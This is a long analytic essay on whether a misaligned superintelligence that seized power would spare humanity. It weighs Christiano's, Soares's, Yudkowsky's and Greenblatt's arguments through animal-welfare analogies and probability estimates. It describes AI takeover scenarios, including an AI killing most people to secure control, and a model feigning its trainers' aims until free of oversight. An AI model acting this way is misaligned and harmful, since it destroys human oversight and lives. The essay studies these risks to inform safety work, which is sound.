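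People kept other horses because they enjoyed them. Numbers have partly recovered since the 1950s, to 9.2 million in 2003 by one industry estimate and 6.65 million in the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* of 2023. Of the 9.2 million, 3.9 million were for recreation, 2.7 million for showing and 0.8 million for racing, according to a breakdown published by US Equestrian. The kinds of horse also changed. Registrations of Thoroughbred foals rose from about 2,000 a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while most working horses and mules disappeared, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024).

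Being likeable saved horses as a species but did little for individual plough horses in 1950. It may not always save the species either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that far fewer horses would have survived if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride.

### Why concern might have to take the right form

Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans could not stay useful to a superintelligent AI, so their survival would depend on whether it cared about them. They doubt that it would care at all, but in If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* they argue that a little concern would probably not be enough anyway. Together with what Soares wrote in an online exchange with Christiano in 2023, the argument runs roughly as follows:

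1. There are many ways to care a little about humans.
2. An AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on its concern.
3. A very capable AI could choose among many possible futures for humans, including futures with altered humans or with substitutes for them.
4. It would choose the future that best suited all its preferences together.
5. Few of the futures it might choose would give people a life they would want, and in many of them people would be dead.

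Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how many ways there are to care by imagining an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, even if they came to deeply regret them. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. They offer these as examples of what could go wrong, not as predictions.

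In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use conservation as evidence that other preferences distort concern. They argue that people, who already favour some species over others, would also change the species they kept if they had better technology. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. People who love nature might still want to make the larvae numb their hosts, or have the flies lay their eggs in plants. Many would gladly get rid of the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about half a million children a year. In the same way, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit out something it found abhorrent in them, such as loneliness or music.

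People have begun to edit nature like this. The United States and its neighbours drove the screwworm out of North America by releasing billions of sterile males, although it returned to Mexico in 2024. But they did it mainly to protect cattle, and people want to eliminate malaria mosquitoes because the mosquitoes kill children. Humans do not harm an AI as these insects harm people and cattle, so it would have less reason to edit them. The pug is better evidence for Soares, because breeders shortened dogs' faces to suit human taste even though dogs with longer faces did people no harm.

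Soares used fish to explain why an AI might not spend even a tiny share of its resources on what people want. He said he might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. Both options cost $5, so the low price doesn't protect the fish from being improved. Another participant in the exchange suspected that an AI which cared about something human-like would prefer an idealised version to existing people. He speculated that for an AI trained on text, the ideal might be a mind even better than humans at producing text.

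### Christiano's reply and what Soares conceded

Christiano thought this misdescribed kindness. He argued that most people would try something else if those they were trying to help hated the help. They would ask what those people wanted and would not kill them after learning that they wanted to live. He allowed that some utilitarians might impose a future that the beneficiaries considered as bad as death, but thought such utilitarians were unusual. In his view, respecting what people want usually includes respecting their autonomy in practice, and avoiding killing them all does not require a complete theory of what they would want on reflection.

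He argued that a slight concern for weak agents is probably not so rare, or so hard to get right, that people should expect to die for lack of it. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and mentioned rapid industrialization and conflict as possible causes.

Soares answered that he was less worried about help that people would reject than about help they would accept. People's preferences are not very consistent, so they might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they hold at the time.

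One reader asked why a helper who feared doing damage would not leave the weaker beings alone. This is a good answer to Soares if the helper wants them to live as they choose, but a weaker one if the helper is confident that its changes are improvements, as the breeders of pugs were. Another reader argued that almost any attempt to work out what humans want would find that they do not want to die. That seems right, so misguided kindness would be more likely to give humans a strange and restricted life than to kill them.

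During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat in this direction, saying he now gave more credence to the idea that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them to suit its preferences instead of killing them. He thought concern for existing agents might be a fairly common result of how minds develop, which plausibly made the chance at least one in a thousand. He did not say what view he would settle on. The chance is very small, but the concession matters because it separates whether people would survive from whether they would like the result.

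### A species that can say what it wants

Animals are a poor test of Christiano's reply because they cannot explain what they want or discuss a plan. Suppose, then, that explorers find 10,000 badger-like animals on a remote island, and that linguists learn their language. People have almost no use for the island and care about the animals a little. The animals ask people to let them live there in peace, to provide a cure for a worm that kills half their young, and not to interfere with their custom of driving out the old to starve.

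If badgers asked to live, people would almost certainly let them. The request is easy to understand, and people would give up almost nothing by granting it. Christiano's account predicts this better than Soares's. People might well daydream about a wiser or prettier species of badger, but few would kill badgers that had asked to live to make room for it.

The cure is a harder case. Each pair has four young, and until now two of the four have died, so the population has stayed the same. With the cure it doubles every generation and reaches 80,000 after three. The island cannot feed that many, so the animals ask for food, and later for contraceptives. They have agreed to every step, yet their great-grandchildren depend on food deliveries and need permission to breed, much like animals in a zoo. Soares fears this kind of outcome. A helper who cared about what the animals wanted would warn them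 before giving them the cure, though the warning would help only if someone could foresee the result. Even with the warning, the animals might still choose the cure, as most human parents would.

People would be most tempted to overrule the animals on their custom of driving out the old. Asking the animals would not settle the matter, because the old might beg for help while the young insisted on the custom. People would have to decide whose wishes counted, and they would probably decide by their own values. Governments have respected the wishes of some weaker human groups and overruled those of others. India forbids visits to North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants drive strangers away with arrows. Canadian and Australian governments took Indigenous children from parents who plainly objected, and said it was for the children's good.

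If people saved the old badgers, most readers would probably call it an improvement, and so might many of the badgers. The badgers are fortunate that humans also dislike starvation. An AI might have less in common with humans, and could find something they treasure as repugnant as they find the badgers' custom. It would then matter a great deal whether the AI's concern included a willingness to stop when people said no.

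## What happens when protection is cheap

People would probably leave the badgers on their island because they have almost no use for it. Farmers have a great deal of use for pigs and hens, and giving these animals decent lives would make meat and eggs more expensive. This difference is the basis of one of the better objections to comparing humans under AI with animals under humans. According to the objection, animals suffer because people would have to give up a lot to spare them, relative to how much people care. An AI that could draw on the resources of many stars would give up almost nothing by sparing humans, so very slight concern might be enough to protect them.

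The objection also implies that if people harm animals mainly because sparing them is expensive, the harm should shrink wherever sparing them becomes cheap.

### Male chicks

The killing of male chicks in hatcheries is one of the cheapest harms to prevent. From the late 1940s, breeders developed separate kinds of chicken for meat and for eggs. Males of the egg-laying kind don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth fattening, so hatcheries gas them or drop them into a grinder, usually within hours of hatching. Rosado (2026) estimates in *Egg production kills more animals than beef, pork, and lamb combined* that the egg industry kills about 14 billion chickens a year, half of them hens that no longer lay well and half male chicks. Orzechowski (2026) gives a somewhat higher number of male chicks in *Nearly Eight Billion Per Year And Counting*.

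Machines can now identify the sex of an embryo inside the egg, so a hatchery can remove the male eggs before they hatch. Some detect feather colour or developing organs through the shell, and others test a drop of fluid for DNA. According to *What In-Ovo Sexing Teaches Us About Innovation*, this adds $1 to $3 to the price of a female chick that would otherwise cost about 75 cents. That is an enormous increase for a hatchery, but it comes to less than a cent an egg over the 350 or so eggs the hen will lay. Someone who eats 280 eggs a year, about the American average, would pay less than $3 more a year, and about one fewer male chick would die in a grinder as a result.

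The technology has spread quickly in Europe. Innovate Animal Ag's *In-Ovo Sexing*, a report from a nonprofit that promotes the technology, estimates that 40% of the European Union's commercial laying hens came from sexed eggs in June 2026, up from 34% fourteen months earlier and a very small share in 2021. The share was at least 85% in Switzerland and about half in Norway, though neither country has a ban. Each country needs only two machines to cover its whole egg supply. In the United States the share was under 1%, although companies with about 4% of the country's hens have said they will switch. Worldwide, the machines have removed about 281 million male embryos in five years, about the number of chicks that hatcheries kill in two weeks.

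In 2019 Germany's highest administrative court ruled that economic interest alone did not justify killing male chicks, but it let hatcheries continue until they had an alternative. The first eggs produced with egg-sexing machines had gone on sale in Berlin the year before, and a ban took effect in 2022. France has also banned the practice, and Italy will in January 2027. Austria has a ban too, but Our World in Data's *Banning of chick culling* (2026) notes an exception for chicks that go into animal feed. The bans in turn gave manufacturers a reason to make their machines faster and cheaper. This is much what the objection predicts, since few people defended grinding up chicks and some governments banned it once stopping cost about a cent an egg.

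But the low price hasn't been enough elsewhere. AgFunderNews' *In-ovo sexing hits 40% penetration in the EU* describes the obstacles. Hatcheries would have to pay for the service, but they sell to farmers, who sell to supermarkets, and only the shopper is likely to value it. One manufacturer reports that big American retailers like the idea but refuse to pay anything extra. His machines also work only on brown eggs, and about 90% of eggs sold in America are white. Dutch hatcheries already own machines because they supply Germany, yet Dutch retailers have resisted the extra cent. Italian farmers may be able to avoid their country's ban by importing hens from places that still kill the males.

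Shoppers put little pressure on retailers because few know about the killing. *Nearly 8 billion male chicks culled per year*, a summary of Orzechowski's report, puts the share who know at 11%. When researchers explain the practice, most people object to it. In Faunalytics' *Consumer Attitudes On In-Ovo Egg Sexing*, more than half of American consumers said they would pay an extra 3 cents an egg, at least three times what sexing costs. Some of them would not really pay that, since people exaggerate in surveys. But the amount they offered is so far above the cost that ignorance and the supply chain probably explain more of the delay than low concern does. With meat, by contrast, informed students kept buying most of what they had bought before.

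Sexing eggs also protects male chicks in an odd sense, since hatcheries destroy them as embryos instead of raising them. Germany at first planned to forbid hatcheries to destroy embryos after the sixth day of incubation, but moved the limit to the twelfth day after research found no sign that embryos feel pain before then. Most of the sexing machines on sale could not have met the six-day limit. People removed the suffering in the cheapest way they could find, which did not include raising the males.

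### Cages

Keeping hens out of cages costs far more than sexing eggs, because the hens need more space and labour. FoodBev, a trade magazine, puts the American cost at 8 to 9 cents an egg for cage-free production and a cent or less for sexing. If cost decided which practice spread, sexing should have spread further.

| | Sexing eggs | Cage-free housing |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per egg (US) | 1 cent or less | 8–9 cents |
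| Americans who find the practice it replaces unacceptable | 85% | 84% |
| Share in the US | under 1% | about 40% |
| Share of hens in the EU | about 40% | about 65% |

Americans object to both practices about equally, so differences in concern don't explain the table either. The main difference is time. Campaigners have worked on cages for decades, "cage-free" is a familiar label, and several states require it. American hatcheries installed their first sexing machines only at the end of 2024. Ten years ago, only 6% of American eggs were cage-free. Britain has made more progress, but over a longer period. Our World in Data's *Three-quarters of eggs produced in the United Kingdom are free-range* puts the free-range share there at 10% in 1996 and 75% in 2025. Going by these cases, a protection that people want and can afford may take ten to thirty years to reach most of the animals it could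 help.

The European Union shows how slowly even a rich and sympathetic government can move. After about 1.4 million citizens signed a petition against cages, the European Commission promised in 2021 to end them. According to Compassion in World Farming's *It’s time to end cages*, a campaign page, the Commission had committed to proposing a law by 2023. It missed that deadline. When it renewed its promise in July 2026, APA-OTS's *EU will Käfighaltung und Kükentöten beenden* (2026), a press release from another campaign group, questioned whether the Commission meant it this time. The petitioners went to court, and Euronews' *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?* (2026) reported in November that the EU's court had ordered the Commission to set a timetable.

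The Commission planned to present its proposal on 9 December 2026. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft that would give hatcheries five years to stop killing chicks and farmers twelve years to give up cages. If the law took effect in 2028, the last cages could remain until 2040, nineteen years after the promise. Farmers usually kill laying hens before they are two years old, so about ten successive flocks would have lived in those cages by then. The Commission estimates that the two reforms together would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg and about half a per cent to the shop price. This estimate is much lower than the American one, partly because two-thirds of European hens are already out of cages and European cages are larger and more expensive than most American ones.

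### Whales

Whaling took longer still to end. In the early nineteenth century people burned whale oil in lamps, and from 1859 kerosene undercut it. But chemists then learned to harden whale oil into a fat for margarine and soap, and faster ships with explosive harpoons could catch species that had been out of reach. In *Emptying the Oceans* (2014), Robert Rocha, Phillip Clapham and Yulia Ivashchenko counted nearly 2.9 million whales killed in the twentieth century, after lamp oil had ceased to be the main reason for hunting them. A substitute lowers the gain from one use of a weaker being, but new technology may create other uses or make the being easier to exploit.

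Cheap vegetable oils replaced whale oil in margarine after the Second World War. Whales were also running out, and Britain gave up Antarctic whaling in 1963 because it was no longer profitable. The public campaign to save the whales came mostly in the 1970s, and the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop all commercial whaling. Concern for whales thus prevailed about 25 years after the oil lost value, when most whaling countries had little left to lose. Japan, Norway and Iceland, where some people still liked whale meat or resented the interference, continued whaling on a much smaller scale.

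Scarcity doesn't explain why the minke whale was protected, though it could otherwise explain the end of whaling without any concern for whales. This small species was still plentiful in 1982, and the whaling commission's own scientists had not advised a halt to all hunting, but member countries protected it anyway. Few of them had whalers, so most gave up little by voting for protection, as one would expect from the objection.

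Soviet whaling is a harder case for the objection. In the decades after the war, Soviet fleets secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported and threw much of the catch away. The country had little use for whale meat and gained almost nothing from the killing, but the crews earned bonuses for meeting targets in a state plan. Nobody with authority over the plan asked whether the whales were worth anything.

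### Cultivated meat

The substitute that would matter most to farmed animals is cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks, without slaughter. The first cultivated burger, which a Dutch team presented in London in 2013, cost about €250,000. American regulators allowed two companies to sell cultivated chicken in 2023, but production remained tiny and expensive. If cultivated meat ever became as cheap and as good as ordinary meat, people who ate it would give up very little to spare the animals.

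Several US states have tried to stop shoppers from choosing cultivated meat by banning its sale. Florida and Alabama did so in 2024. Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska followed in 2025, and Indiana and Texas passed two-year bans. Supporters said the laws would protect ranchers, and they questioned whether the meat was safe. Hardly any shop in the country sold it when the bans passed, so few shoppers could have faced any risk from it.

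These bans show that a change can be cheap for a society as a whole and still ruin some of its members. A shopper who switched might save money, but a rancher would lose his living, so the rancher has more reason to write to his legislator. Some people also value ranching and real meat for their own sake, and a substitute that tasted exactly the same would still not give them all they wanted. Americans haven't yet had a cheap substitute, so the bans don't show that they would reject one.

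### What sparing humans would cost an AI

A single AI that had taken over would have no retailers to persuade or ranchers to appease, and it would probably know what it was doing to people. It would therefore avoid several of the obstacles that delay protection for animals even when that protection requires little sacrifice. How much this would help people depends on what the AI would give up to protect them.

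Christiano, replying to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thought most societies would spend much more than that on many minor aims, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He argued that even a tiny preference about whether humans live would outweigh such a small gain.

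In his view, protecting people would mainly delay an AI. An AI that built factories and power plants as fast as it could would wreck the climate that people depend on. Keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt, in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, also estimates that the delay would probably be under a month, and very likely under a year. He thinks it would use up well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could reach in the long run.

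The fraction is this small because both men assume an AI that wants resources from a vast region of space and is willing to wait for them. As the universe expands, some galaxies move too far away for anything leaving Earth ever to reach them. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the annual loss at about one part in five billion. At that rate, a month's delay would forfeit about one part in 60 billion, well within Christiano's range. The fraction would be much larger for an AI that cared only about what it could do on Earth.

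Keeping people alive also takes fewer resources than leaving their world intact. Greenblatt thinks an AI could preserve the Earth for less than a billionth of its resources. It could save more by boiling the oceans and moving people into shelters. It could save the most by scanning people's brains and keeping them as computer simulations, perhaps for a trillionth of its resources. An AI with barely any concern for people might choose the option that uses the least, as egg producers did when they found a way to avoid killing chicks without having to raise any.

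### A little sunlight

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers them by imagining an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. It would have to leave a gap for daylight to reach the Earth. If r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the sun, the share of sunlight that the AI would lose is

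πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is a little under half a billionth. The same share of French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is about $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

Readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity. They added that he has to refuse most requests, since giving $77 to everyone alive would cost more than $600 billion, while the AI would have only one Earth to spare. And people would be asking the AI to let them keep something, which most of us grant more readily than a gift. Another reader replied that humans might not be the only claimants, since an AI could feel it owed as much to earlier AI models or to other species.

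Extra claimants would matter only if they were very numerous, since an AI could give half a billionth of the sunlight to each of about 20 million claimants using one per cent of the total. The outcome depends on whether the AI gives their claims any weight. Yudkowsky makes much the same point when he writes that Arnault could buy a $77 biscuit if he wanted to, where the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Living human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total, a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth alone, so an AI that cared about people would need very little of the solar system's energy to keep them alive.

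Yudkowsky's argument is about an indifferent AI, so it does not apply to Christiano's view, which assumes an AI that gives humans slightly more than zero weight. The two disagree about where that weight would come from and what form it would take, not about the sunlight.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt tries to base a forecast on how few resources protection would take. He assumes misaligned AI systems have taken over, and counts as dead anyone they alter beyond recognition without informed consent. He calls his numbers guesses, and they are useful mainly because he shows how they relate to each other.

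He first estimates the chance that industrial expansion by AI systems would kill a large share of humanity. He gives an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as aliens they might meet later, would reward them for it. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that one exists and works is 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result slightly. The chance that AI systems would not want to expand quickly raises it a little more. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large share of humanity.

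He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A large share die in another 10% of cases; about 30% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| AI wants to kill people or do something as bad to them | 4% | Many die in another 4% of cases |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, counting extinction |
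| Together | about 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points (0.75 × 0.35) and brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity. The 35% is roughly what his separate figures imply if the causes are independent.

This result depends almost entirely on the 85% chance that the AI cares at least a little about humans. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%, mostly because of the prospect of future trade with aliens. If we use 12% in the same calculation, the chance that a small motive exists and works falls to about 10%, and industrial expansion would then kill most people in roughly nine takeovers out of ten. The less likely the AI is to have a reason to spare humans, the less it matters that sparing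 them would take few resources. Foreign admirers paid to protect mountain gorillas, but we know of no aliens who might pay to protect humans.

### When the price is higher than it looks

Greenblatt lists several conditions, including impatience, under which a slight motive to spare humans would fail even though sparing them takes only a tiny share of what the AI will eventually own. If an AI valued anything it got a year from now half as much as the same thing today, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it wanted by about 6%. A motive worth a billionth of that value would be far too weak to justify the delay. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would probably gain less from a takeover and be more willing to make a deal.

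Rivalry can have the same effect. Two AI systems racing to control the solar system might each lose a large share of it by falling a few days behind. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, since a delay that doesn't matter to AI systems as a group could decide which of them wins. Soares thinks long fights over resources are less likely, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. Egg producers face a milder form of the problem, as Dutch hatcheries worry that a national rule on chicks would drive away foreign customers who won't pay the extra cent.

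An AI might also care slightly about humans and never get round to acting on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their other work, though he thinks an AI that was reorganising whole planets might be better at it. The killing of male chicks fits his observation. Most Americans object to it, and stopping it would cost each of them less than $3 a year, but for decades almost nobody did anything about it.

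The most serious exception is the takeover itself, when an AI does not yet have resources to spare. Once it controls everything, protecting humans would take very little. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could keep humans from causing it serious trouble with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in his exchange with Soares pointed out that providing several superintelligent guards for every person would take only slightly more resources than feeding the people. But while the AI is still fighting for control, humans can switch off power stations, fire missiles or, as Soares emphasises, build a second superintelligence to compete with it. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all.

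An AI that would gladly set aside a billionth of its wealth for humans once it was safe might still kill most of them to become safe. Suppose it has a 95% chance of keeping power if it kills most people and a 90% chance if it spares them. By sparing them, it gives up 5% of everything it hopes to gain, which is 50 million times the share it would set aside. Even if killing people improved its chances by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the gain would be 10,000 times that share.

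Killing people might also reduce an AI's chances of taking over, because people could retaliate and the AI may need human allies and workers for a time. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill almost nobody or most of humanity, and that weaker AI systems would be more likely to kill on a large scale because humans would pose a greater threat to them.

American wolves show how much timing can matter. Ranchers and government hunters killed nearly all the wolves in the western United States because they ate livestock, and the last packs in Yellowstone National Park were gone by 1926. Seventy years later, the country was far richer and wolves threatened few people's income, so the government brought 31 wolves from Canada to the park. Americans could have afforded to compensate every rancher in 1926 too, for a tiny share of what the country would later earn, but nobody weighed the matter that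 way at the time. The wolves came back only because Canada still had some, whereas humanity has no second population elsewhere.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The researcher John Clark Levin accepts much of Greenblatt's approach but doubts that an AI would kill a middling share of humanity. He puts the chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, at 29%. He puts the chance that AI kills less than 1% of people at 63%, and the chance of anything in between at only 8%. These estimates don't assume an AI takeover. If one happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. That figure follows if takeovers make up the 29% and the 8%, and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 0.89.

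Levin's main reason is that people would resist. If the oceans began to boil, they would fight as hard as they could, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Defences also tend to hold for a while and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they overflow, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares the result to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He adds that AI systems that misbehave today often seem confused or malicious, and such an AI might never work out that sparing humans would take few resources.

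The argument about resistance is strong if an AI has to fight for control, but weaker if people lose it gradually by handing over armies, factories and power grids that they later cannot take back. They might then be unable to resist by the time the environment began to fail, and an AI with no reason to fear them could do a great deal of damage without killing them all.

Large animals that could not fight back have usually ended up somewhere between safety and extinction. Whalers killed more than 99% of the blue whales around Antarctica and stopped when the rest were too few to be worth chasing. Wild land mammal populations have also shrunk greatly, though most of the species survive. Such outcomes are common when the stronger party wants something the weaker one has and does not fear it. Wolves did frighten people and caused them losses, and people tried to exterminate them across much of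 their range, as Levin would expect. If humans were the weaker party, whether they fared like the whales or the wolves might depend on how long they remained a threat, but by surrendering early they would lose whatever chance they had of winning.

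## Whether training on human data passes on human concern

Whales and wolves had no influence over what whalers and ranchers cared about, and no animal chose what early humans learned from or deliberately rewarded them for kindness to animals. AI developers, by contrast, choose the text a model learns from and reward it for treating people well. If earlier animals could have made humans value animal welfare, they might have prevented factory farming. People still have the opportunity to make AI value human welfare. Even modest success could matter a great deal, because Greenblatt's forecast depends heavily on whether an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive.

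### What developers can and cannot choose

Developers train a language model in two main stages. They first have a neural network predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans, and slightly adjust the network's internal numbers as it goes to improve its predictions. They then have it answer questions and carry out tasks, score the results, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They are thus searching for a network that scores well, and they never write down its motives.

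A network that is kind to people because it cares about them gets the same training score as one that is kind because kindness scores well. The two might behave differently only once kindness was no longer rewarded, which could be after a takeover. This weakens the argument that humans are safer than animals because humans create AI.

Animal breeding gives some hope that selecting for behaviour can also produce the right motives. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms, choosing the parents by how tamely they behaved towards people. By the tenth generation, about 18% of the cubs whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, and the share eventually passed 70%. Belyaev did not know which genes or brain circuits he was selecting, but he got foxes that seem to like people. Unlike a fox, however, a capable AI might work out what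 its trainers want and pretend to share their aims until it is free of their control.

### Christiano's inference from humans

Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up slightly kind even if its developers failed to give it the goals they wanted. In his 2023 exchange with Soares, he reasoned from humans, the only powerful minds anyone has observed dealing with weaker ones. Evolution did not select for human kindness to other species, yet by his estimate humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weak agents want. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found it odd to be so sure that AI would be a million times less kind than the one known example.

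A single case can be strong evidence against the claim that something is extremely rare. Suppose someone is 90% sure that only one powerful mind in a thousand is kind at all, and gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that half of them are. The first powerful mind she meets turns out to be kind. Her confidence that kindness is common should then be

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98

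A trait found in one mind is evidence that other minds have it only if we did not pick the trait because the first mind had it. People think to ask whether AI will like art only because they like art themselves, so it would be a mistake to infer from their liking it that AI probably will too. Christiano argues that kindness is different, because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind to them, however kind or unkind they were themselves.

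The calculation also treats humans and AI as two draws from the same pool, which Yudkowsky rejects. In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from particular features of human evolution. Early humans needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly, so a general warmth towards the people around them served instead. They also used empathy to understand other people. Religion and a belief in objective morality helped too, and humans might never have developed either. On this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind, and an AI almost none. Soares likewise thinks that the way humans care about weaker beings depends on accidents of human history that an AI is unlikely to share.

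Christiano replied that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less unusual. Suppose there are ten causes, each with an even chance of arising in a new kind of mind. If kindness needs all ten, about one mind in a thousand will have it, but if any one is enough, all but about one in a thousand will. Christiano thinks the causes on Yudkowsky's list mostly add up instead of depending on each other, and he sees no argument that humans got an unusually favourable set. He also pointed to causes that apply to AI. It learns to imitate humans, who are often kind, and training rewards it for being kind to humans.

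Psychopaths are some evidence for Yudkowsky's side. They grow up with the same laws, religions and need for favours as everyone else, and many understand kindness very well, but they care little about other people's suffering. This suggests that kindness is hard to develop without at least one ingredient that psychopaths lack. An AI could likewise learn all about kindness from human writing without becoming kind.

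Yudkowsky expects that training an AI to be kind will leave it with some odd substitute for kindness, much as evolution's pressure to eat well and have children left humans with ice cream and condoms. Christiano accepts that this could lower the chance of real kindness to about 50%, or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero. In Soares's restatement, Christiano's argument starts from a chance of about 50%, based on the one known case, and arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10% but not to 0.1%. Soares did not endorse these numbers, and guessed that much of the disagreement was about what it means to care about others' preferences in a reasonable way.

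Christiano found one counterargument compelling. Evolution formed human feelings while humans were not very clever. If it had kept optimizing those feelings as humans grew smarter, humans would eventually have stopped being so kind. Developers do keep training AI as it grows smarter. Christiano answered that further training would remove kindness only if kindness lowered an AI's scores. Writing software seldom rewards unkindness, so an AI's kindness might survive a great deal of such training. He agreed that an AI would lose its kindness if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap, perhaps including fighting a war or driving competitors out of business.

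### Whether kindness would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, thought it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would have something like concern for others. He doubted that this concern would still protect humans once the AI had become much more capable and thought harder about it. Respecting what existing weak agents want depends on ideas such as "existing", "agent" and "want", and he expected a better mind to find these ideas confused. He imagined someone from a pre-modern age who is surprised that people of the future do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Those people do nothing because they no longer think gods are a useful way to describe anything they care about, not because they have become callous.

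Habryka thought that he too might, after enough reflection, stop giving special weight to the beings who happen to be alive now over others who could exist instead. Christiano did not believe that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings given time to think, and expected most people to find the claim implausible. Another participant argued that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own development towards something recognisably kind, because it would not want to become a mind that horrified it.

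The comparison with gods is weaker than it looks. People stopped believing in sky gods largely because they lacked evidence that any existed, but a superintelligence would know that humans exist, and humans could tell it that they wanted to live. Reflection has also often increased people's concern for weaker beings, as it did for the students who bought less meat after discussing the ethics of eating it. Habryka's point is stronger if an AI has only copied its concern from people, because the AI might drop that concern on finding that none of its other goals supported it.

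### Which human attitudes models pick up

People hold many different attitudes that an AI could take on. A reader of the exchange pointed out that kindness varies enormously between people and depends on whom they count as one of their own. Francis of Assisi preached to animals, while Spinoza thought people could use them as they pleased. A model that has learned to imitate many kinds of people might behave like either, depending on the circumstances.

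Human writing contains a great deal of concern for humans, some concern for animals, and a common assumption that beings with better minds may use those with lesser ones. Tests of how language models treat animals help show which of these attitudes the models have learned. Developers have put much less work into teaching models to protect animals than to protect people, so these tests come closer than tests about people to showing what models learn from the data alone.

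Thilo Hagendorff, Peter Singer and others described speciesist bias in language models in 2022, when the models were far weaker. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 newer models on 1,003 remarks, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, they classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned remarks about fur most often (49%) and remarks about meat least often (28%), which fits Western opinion fairly well. When the researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, the models went along with it 59% of the time, but they refused 95% of the time when the animals were cats, dogs and dolphins.

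In another of their studies, six of seven models scored well below the American average on a scale of speciesism. Yet these models nearly always chose to save one human from a sinking boat over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than American adults. Responses to dilemmas about who should get a life-saving medicine may explain this. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, people favoured the human, but the models were indifferent. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee.

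A model that ranks beings by mental ability has grounds for ranking a superintelligence above people, whereas simple favouritism towards humans would protect them from any machine, however intelligent. Ranking by mental ability is the more enlightened attitude, but in this respect it is also more worrying. The result is tentative because the dilemmas drew attention to mental ability, and Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that the models might have relied on any other trait that was equally prominent.

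*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates how models trade some beings off against others. For each good, such as lives in a particular country, it fits a curve in which the good's value to the model rises with the logarithm of its quantity. The curves show how much of one good the model treats as equal to a given amount of another. GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans, which would be a machine version of speciesism if it reflected a settled preference.

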